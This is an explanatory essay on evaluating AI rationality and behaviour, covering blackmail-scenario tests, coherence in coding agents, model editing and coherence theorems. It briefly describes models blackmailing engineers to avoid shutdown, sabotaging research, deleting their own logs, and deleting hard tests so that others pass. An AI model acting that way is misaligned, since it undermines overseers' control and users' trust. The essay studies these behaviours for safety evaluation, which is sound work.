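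A dataset that resembled the tests less did just as well. In its examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result of about 85 million tokens of the other examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended heavily on the final step in making the dataset, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

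A model that had only learned to associate certain scenarios with refusing shouldn't have improved this much by giving advice. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that giving advice taught the model ethical reasoning, which would explain why it applied what it learned from other people's dilemmas to its own. The model may therefore have come to base its refusals on the considerations it had learned to explain.

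But some of the study's other results fit a different explanation. Fictional stories about AIs behaving well also reduced harmful actions, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and gave no reasons against blackmail. The training may have given the model a kinder or more cautious character, which led to both the good explanations and the good behaviour. If so, the model could write an excellent argument against blackmail that had little to do with why it refused. The model also wrote these explanations for users, with extended reasoning turned off, so the results don't show whether it would give the same reasons in a private chain of thought.

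One test of the original Claude Sonnet 4 resembles the experiment with the capitals. The model was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The different name was no reason to sabotage the research, though it may have led the model to play a different character.

An evaluator could use similar changes to test what the trained model's refusals depend on. The tests count harmful actions, so a model that refused every drastic action would get a perfect score without weighing any reasons. She could give the trained model one scenario in which it can stop an engineer from shutting it down by threatening to reveal his affair, and another in which it can stop him from wiping the wrong server by sending an urgent warning. A model that refuses because blackmail is wrong should send the warning but not the threat, whatever its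 name is.

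## Interpreting a failed test, and why coherence matters

An evaluator gives the coding agent the same files in two separate sessions. In one, she asks whether the app encrypts the passwords it saves, and the agent says yes. In the other, she asks whether the app saves passwords in plain text, and the agent says yes again. The answers can't both be true, so the agent appears to violate the requirement of consistency. But there are other explanations, and she should rule them out before she calls the agent irrational.

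### Five questions about one contradiction

She can ask these questions in order:

1. Did she measure the attitudes wrongly?
2. Did the answers come from different subjects?
3. Does an accepted exception to the requirement apply?
4. Was the agent meeting some other standard?
5. If none of these explains the clash, is the agent irrational?

The order matters because there is no point asking whether an exception excuses two beliefs if the agent never had one of them.

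She first checks the measurement. "Plain text" is ambiguous, since the agent might think she is asking about what users type rather than what the app stores. So she puts each question in ten wordings and asks each wording ten times, always in a new session. If the agent says in 96 of 100 answers that the app encrypts passwords, but in only 20 of 100 that it stores them in plain text, her original result was probably an accident of wording. Suppose instead that the figures are 96 and 91. She also asks the agent to write code that reads a saved password. Sometimes the code decrypts the password first and sometimes it doesn't, so the problem isn't confined to what the agent says.

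These answers came from separate sessions, so they may belong to different agents. To test a single agent, she has to ask both questions in one session, with some work in between. Conflicting answers would also be more telling there, because the agent's first answer is in its context when it gives the second. Suppose the agent says yes to both again.

Most of the usual exceptions don't fit. Two confident beliefs aren't like a book of 100 claims whose preface admits that some are probably wrong, and nobody needs a long proof to see this conflict. But the agent could be like someone who doesn't know that Batman is Bruce Wayne. The code calls the password file "vault", and an old note calls it "the login table". An agent that took these for two files could reasonably believe that the app encrypts one but not the other. She tells it that they are the same file and confirms that it can see the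 conflict between the two claims, but it still makes both.

Next she looks for another standard that the agent might have been meeting. The system prompt might include an instruction to repeat the company's advertising to anyone who asks about security. In that case, the agent's claim about encryption could come from obedience rather than belief. She can delete that instruction and ask again. She will find it harder to rule out that the agent is reproducing contradictory text from its training.

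If the clash remains after all this, the agent is probably irrational. This is an argument by elimination, so she should look for positive evidence too. Worsnip's account suggests showing the agent its two answers. If it then checks the code and withdraws one, that is some evidence that it really had both beliefs. She still has to read the code herself to find out which belief is false.

Calling the agent irrational also commits her to a view about its mind. If Gottlieb and colleagues are right that anything irrational thinks, nobody can consistently call a model irrational and also deny that it can think. Their argument is about bad inferences, so it fits less well when the agent has two stored beliefs it has never considered together. For something that is irrational in general, they suggest the weaker conclusion that it *can* think.

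Evaluators usually have many contradictions to explain. Suppose a model gives 100 contradictory pairs of answers. Rewording the questions removes 45, asking within one session removes another 30, exceptions cover 5, and instructions explain 10, which leaves 10 candidates for irrationality. A report that the model "contradicted itself 100 times" would be accurate but misleading. Publishing the number removed at each step would be more useful.

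### Learning contradictory text well

Hofweber and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness can face two competing norms. Because it aims at truth, it should have consistent beliefs. But as a machine-learning model, it is also supposed to capture its training text, which is full of contradictions. Suppose half the web pages about a password library say that it encrypts by default and half say that it doesn't. If a model asserts both, its answers alone don't show whether it failed to be consistent or succeeded in learning the pages.

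The conflict may explain a contradiction without excusing it. A child whose parents tell her opposite things about God has a good explanation for her contradictory beliefs, but they are still contradictory. The same goes for a model that aims at truth. The competing norm would excuse the model only if it was reproducing two kinds of web page without believing either. The conflict matters more for the question Hofweber and colleagues want to answer, which is whether rational norms have any effect on models, as they do on people. People are often irrational, but the norms often push them in the right direction.

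To answer it, they propose controlling the training text. They argue that if developers pre-trained a model only on consistent text, any inconsistency in its beliefs would be a rational failure. If the text were slightly inconsistent, the model's degree of incoherence might correspond to a degree of irrationality.

Nobody can run this experiment on today's large models, because their training text is enormous and known to be inconsistent. Checking a large body of text for consistency is also extremely hard. Even for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether they can all be true together is NP-complete, which means roughly that every known method can take impractically long on large cases. Hofweber and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will need artificial text.

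*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* trained a small model with 83 million parameters on 204 million generated tokens about an invented world, using names and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The model memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts, but its probabilities broke the laws of probability even before anyone edited it. On a scale where 0 is perfect, its error was 0.22 for negations and 0.40 for sentences that call a claim true or false. These results are less encouraging than Hofweber and colleagues suggest when they take the project largely to support the view that rational norms are effective.

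The researchers suggest that the model memorised sentences containing words such as "not" without learning what the words mean, and that a larger model might do better. If so, the proposed control is incomplete, because a model trained on perfectly consistent text might still contradict itself if it doesn't understand negation. Such contradictions would show a lack of ability rather than irrationality.

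This experiment also differed in two ways from the control that Hofweber and colleagues describe. The researchers deliberately made the text noisy, so it sometimes included different answers about the same person. They also only pre-trained the model, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view it was probably arational, unless the invented text counts as text selected for its truth. A better experiment would train one model on consistent text and another on inconsistent text, fine-tune both for truthfulness, and check that both understand "not". If the two models then contradicted themselves equally often, inconsistent training text couldn't be the main cause.

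Failures after editing are similarly hard to diagnose. In one case, the researchers edited the model's belief about where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the invented world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change. When an edit should have changed a dependent fact, the edited model got that fact right only 1% of the time. The paper lists three possible causes of such failures in fine-tuned models: a poor editing method, a limited ability to keep beliefs consistent, and an aim of modelling the training text rather than being consistent.

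It also considers the possibility that a language model is more like a database than a thinker. A library catalogue that gives two publication dates for one book isn't irrational, and whoever made the catalogue is at fault. Similarly, if a model merely stored information, its developers would be responsible for its contradictions.

### Strange behaviour in models and in other cultures

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, ask how language models can be so impressive and yet behave in apparently irrational ways. They compare this with a puzzle that social scientists have long faced in studying other cultures, where they must work out how to understand strange behaviour and whether it is ever appropriate to call it irrational. They argue that the pragmatic and pluralist approaches social scientists developed can also help us decide when a language model's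 behaviour is irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

A famous case from the older debate involves the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1920s. The Azande believed that men inherit witchcraft from their fathers. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so is every man in his clan. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande saw the sense of this argument but didn't accept its conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch later argued that they weren't trying to build a theory of witchcraft, and that a European who pressed their ideas to a contradiction had misunderstood them.

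An evaluator could treat the agent's answers about passwords the same way, trying several kinds of explanation and keeping the one that best predicts what will happen next. Perhaps the agent was summarising an advertisement in one answer and auditing the code in the other, so the two were never meant to fit together. If so, stating the purpose of each question should remove the clash. Perhaps the file was so long that the agent received only half of it, which is a non-rational explanation, and a shorter file should help. Or perhaps the agent had all the information and failed to put it together, in which case asking it to compare its answers should help more than shortening the file.

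The comparison with other cultures has limits. Winch had grounds for saying what Zande talk about witchcraft was for, because it belonged to a way of life that an anthropologist could observe for years. A model's odd answer may have no purpose beyond the conversation, so a charitable interpreter could invent a purpose for almost anything it writes. This is harder to do if each interpretation must predict something new.

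*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) is more suspicious of psychological explanations. It warns against assuming that human-like behaviour in a model deserves human-like judgements of fault or intention. Researchers who don't treat deceptive behaviour as a human-like intention to deceive, for example, may be more likely to look for causes in the training data or in what reinforcement learning rewarded. This is good practical advice, but a failure with such a cause can still be irrational. If a person contradicts herself because she hasn't slept, her beliefs are still inconsistent.

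### Why be rational?

Even if the agent really is irrational, it isn't obvious what is bad about that. Niko Kolodny raised this challenge about people in 2005 when he asked "Why be rational?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question makes sense only for structural rationality, which concerns whether one's attitudes fit together. Asking why one should respond correctly to reasons amounts to asking what reason there is to do what there is reason to do. But someone who already has reasons for or against each of her attitudes can sensibly ask why they should also fit together.

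#### The bootstrapping objection

The claim that people always have some reason to be coherent invites bootstrapping. For example, if the enkratic requirement has narrow scope, Ava would have a reason to intend mass murder just because she believes she ought to end all human life.

The wide-scope version seems to avoid this, because she can satisfy it by giving up the belief. Joseph Raz argued that the problem comes back:

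1. Suppose Ava has a reason to satisfy the wide-scope requirement.
2. A reason to achieve something is also a reason to take any effective means to it.
3. Forming the murderous intention is an effective means of satisfying the requirement.
4. So Ava has a reason to form that intention.

Some philosophers reject the second step, at least as a general principle. You have a reason to stop a tap from dripping, and demolishing the house would stop it, but that doesn't seem to give you a reason to demolish the house. Kieran Setiya's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it uses a weaker principle, that a reason to achieve an end is also a reason to take the *necessary* means to it. If Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief, forming the intention is her only way to satisfy the requirement. Broome and others reject even this principle.

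#### Agency, self-government and being understood

Other philosophers try to say what coherence is good for. Christine Korsgaard argues that agency depends on it. Someone who intended ends but never any means to them would hardly be acting at all, so anyone with a reason to be an agent seems to have a reason to be coherent. The main difficulty is that people can be quite incoherent and still be agents. A dieter who orders dessert against his own judgement is still an agent, so the need to be one doesn't give him a reason to avoid this lapse.

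Michael Bratman argues that self-government gives us a reason to be coherent. People govern their lives partly through plans, and a woman who intends to write a novel but never intends to sit down and write is not governing that part of her life. He replies to Setiya that this reason doesn't apply to people who are psychologically unable to change the attitudes involved. Brunero and Kiesewetter have challenged his view. One worry is that the reply leaves some incoherence unexplained. Suppose a man can't shake off his intention to win back his former wife, believes that this requires an apology, and doesn't intend to apologise. Bratman's reason no longer applies to him, but he seems just as incoherent as someone who could change his mind.

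Carl Mildenberger thinks coherence matters because it lets other people interpret us. But people don't always have a reason to be understood. A poker player has good reasons to baffle her opponents, and a man hiding from a violent relative may have reasons to baffle everyone. We can also interpret someone whose attitudes clash a little. For example, we understand Ali's three beliefs about Superman well enough to see what is wrong with them.

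According to the encyclopedia, no existing proposal has clearly escaped both the objection that coherence isn't always needed for the supposed benefit and the objection that people don't always have a reason to want that benefit. Some philosophers, including Nicholas Southwood, therefore hold that we have a basic reason to be coherent that needs no further justification, much as H. A. Prichard thought that morality needs none. Critics reply that it seems fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake.

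Kolodny also doubts that a reason to be coherent would be useful in our thinking. People normally believe things because of the evidence, not because those beliefs fit their other ones. If someone offered you $1,000 to have consistent views about the password file, the offer wouldn't help you work out whether the app encrypts the file.

He has his own explanation of why coherence seems to matter. Ava thinks she ought to end human life, so from her point of view she has conclusive reasons to intend it. That is why the requirement seems to have authority over her, even if she has no real reason to comply. This is a plausible account of akrasia. It works less well for someone who simply has contradictory beliefs, since she may have no beliefs about what she has reason to believe. It also doesn't explain why other people, who don't share Ava's view of her reasons, criticise her for being incoherent.

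### Whose reason is it?

An AI system's makers and users may have reasons to want it to be coherent even if the system itself has no reason to be, just as a guitarist has a reason to want a guitar in tune although the guitar has none. The answers that appeal to agency and self-government are about a thinker's own reasons, and they carry over to AI only in part.

Korsgaard's answer applies to the coding agent if it is an agent at all, with the same difficulty about single lapses. It may also have less force than it does for people, who can't easily stop being agents. A company can switch a language model from working as an agent to translating text, and it isn't clear that the model has any reason to prefer being an agent. Bratman's answer seems even weaker. The coding agent's goals mostly come from its users, so when it matches its means to its ends, it may be helping them carry out their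 plans rather than governing itself. Its developers might not want it to govern itself, since they may need it to drop a goal when someone tells it to.

Mildenberger's answer to why coherence matters applies best to AI systems, though it is mainly the people interpreting a system who have a reason to want it to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues think that we can explain and predict the behaviour of language models with our ordinary tools, even though it is unclear how coherent the models are. Those tools work better on a more coherent system. If the coding agent says that the tests must pass and usually acts accordingly, its users can plan around what it says.

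This reason doesn't depend on whether the agent is subject to rational requirements. A station notice board with two contradictory departure times is arational, but passengers have good reason to want one of them removed. Developers can therefore try to make a model more coherent without first answering Kolodny's challenge, though they need to show that the benefits of coherence outweigh the drawbacks.

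*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues, under the heading "coherence at all cost", that an agent shouldn't spend all its time and energy keeping its beliefs coherent, because it has other goals. For example, a coding agent that checked every line of every log against everything it believed would never release an app. People who notice something confusing usually think about it for a while and then get on with their day, which the paper considers rational.

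Coherence can also make a system seem more trustworthy than it is. Suppose developers train the agent to give the same answer about passwords every time, and it settles on saying that the app encrypts them. If that is false, the training has removed the contradiction that led the evaluator to read the code, and the passwords are still in plain text. Developers who want users to trust the agent need to reward accuracy too.

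#### Making Ava more coherent

Suppose Ava believes she ought to end all human life but doesn't intend to. She takes a pill that makes her intentions follow her beliefs about what she ought to do, so she now intends to end all human life and is no longer akratic. She also believes that this requires a deadly virus, but she doesn't yet intend to make one. A second pill makes her intend whatever she believes her ends require. She is now more coherent than ever, but also far more dangerous, because her incoherence had been protecting everyone else.

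Ava would have become equally coherent by giving up her belief. Whether an increase in coherence is good therefore depends on which attitude changes, and a coherence score doesn't record that. Suppose the coding agent has concluded that it ought to delete its own logs but doesn't intend to. Training that rewards it for acting on its conclusions could remove the conflict by making it delete the logs. Before rewarding coherence in general, developers should check which attitudes the system changes when its attitudes conflict.

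If an AI system believes it ought to delete its logs but doesn't intend to, it might still form the intention later, and its incoherence makes it harder to predict when. It is therefore better to correct the belief than to keep the system incoherent.

### Will advanced agents become coherent anyway?

Some AI safety researchers expect advanced agents to become coherent whatever anyone thinks of the philosophical arguments, because incoherent agents can lose money or other things they value. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

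1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own lights than another available one, unless its choices can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents won't choose such strategies.
3. So their choices will be representable as maximising expected utility.

People who use this argument often go on to suggest that such agents would try to acquire power and resist shutdown, so it matters a good deal whether the argument works.

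The conclusion that advanced AI will maximise expected utility is a forecast, whereas philosophers use money pumps to argue about how people's preferences *ought* to be structured. Many philosophers also deny that being exploitable is what makes someone irrational. A human bettor with incoherent credences would be certain to lose only to someone who knew her mind completely, and such people are rare. The risk is greater for a language model, because anyone who can run a copy can ask it thousands of questions and work out which bets it will accept. That gives the model's owner a practical reason to remove the incoherence, but it doesn't show that every advanced agent will end up maximising expected utility.

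#### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it isn't about losses. The Dutch book results do concern losses, but they restrict only an agent's credences, not its preferences.

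Completeness, one of the four axioms, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

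An agent with a gap in its preferences could trade its way to a loss, but Thornley points out that its preferences don't force it to. It might swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either. It would then be a dollar worse off. The agent can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

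The policy protects the agent from every money pump aimed at its incomplete preferences. Thornley also shows that the agent never has to act against a preference to follow the policy if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. So an agent could avoid this kind of exploitation without maximising expected utility.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that advanced agents *must* have complete preferences. But an agent can follow the policy only if it knows what it has already turned down. A language model that gives up the egg in one session and receives the second offer in another has no record of the first trade unless someone gives it one. Whether such a system avoids exploitation may depend as much on how its developers handle memory as on its preferences.

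Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They would count any result that derives some kind of coherence from the absence of some kind of self-defeating behaviour. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) gives a result for a simplified setting in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. A result of this kind shows that avoiding waste can require some coherence, but real-world agents also face uncertainty.

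#### A penny for any risk

The philosopher Adam Bales raises a different problem in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* In *Summary*, Harris lists three claims that would together let us predict how AI will behave: it will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do.

Bales rejects the second claim because of continuity, another of the four axioms. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between A and C to a guarantee of B, as long as the chance of C is small enough. An agent that violated this might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, or a 1% risk, or a 0.1% risk, and so on without limit. This isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return for its penny, though it may seem foolish. Bales adds that an advanced system could have such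 preferences for an intelligible reason, such as considering the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad.

He doesn't accept the claim that AI will avoid exploitation either. The argument is that developers will work hard to make advanced systems capable, and that exploitable systems are less capable. That gives developers a reason to fix faults that people actually exploit. But some faults do almost no harm, and fixing them might make the system slower or worse at its job. Humans have built successful companies despite having preferences that psychologists can easily show to be inconsistent.

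Even if an agent did maximise expected utility, that alone wouldn't tell us much about what it would do. One coding agent might maximise the number of tests that pass, and another the number of satisfied customers. Both would be coherent, but the first might delete the difficult tests. Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an advanced agent is likely to have may sometimes matter more than finding a formal model of how it decides.

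In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues for the more modest forecast stated in the title. By goal-directed behaviour, Grace means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This forecast seems much easier to defend. A company whose agent paid $40 for nothing would want to fix it, and competitors would want to fix theirs. But other forces, such as the cost of computing, can work against this one. An agent with a policy like Thornley's could also satisfy the company while its preferences remained incomplete. And the fix would make the agent better at pursuing whatever goals it already had, as the second pill did for Ava.
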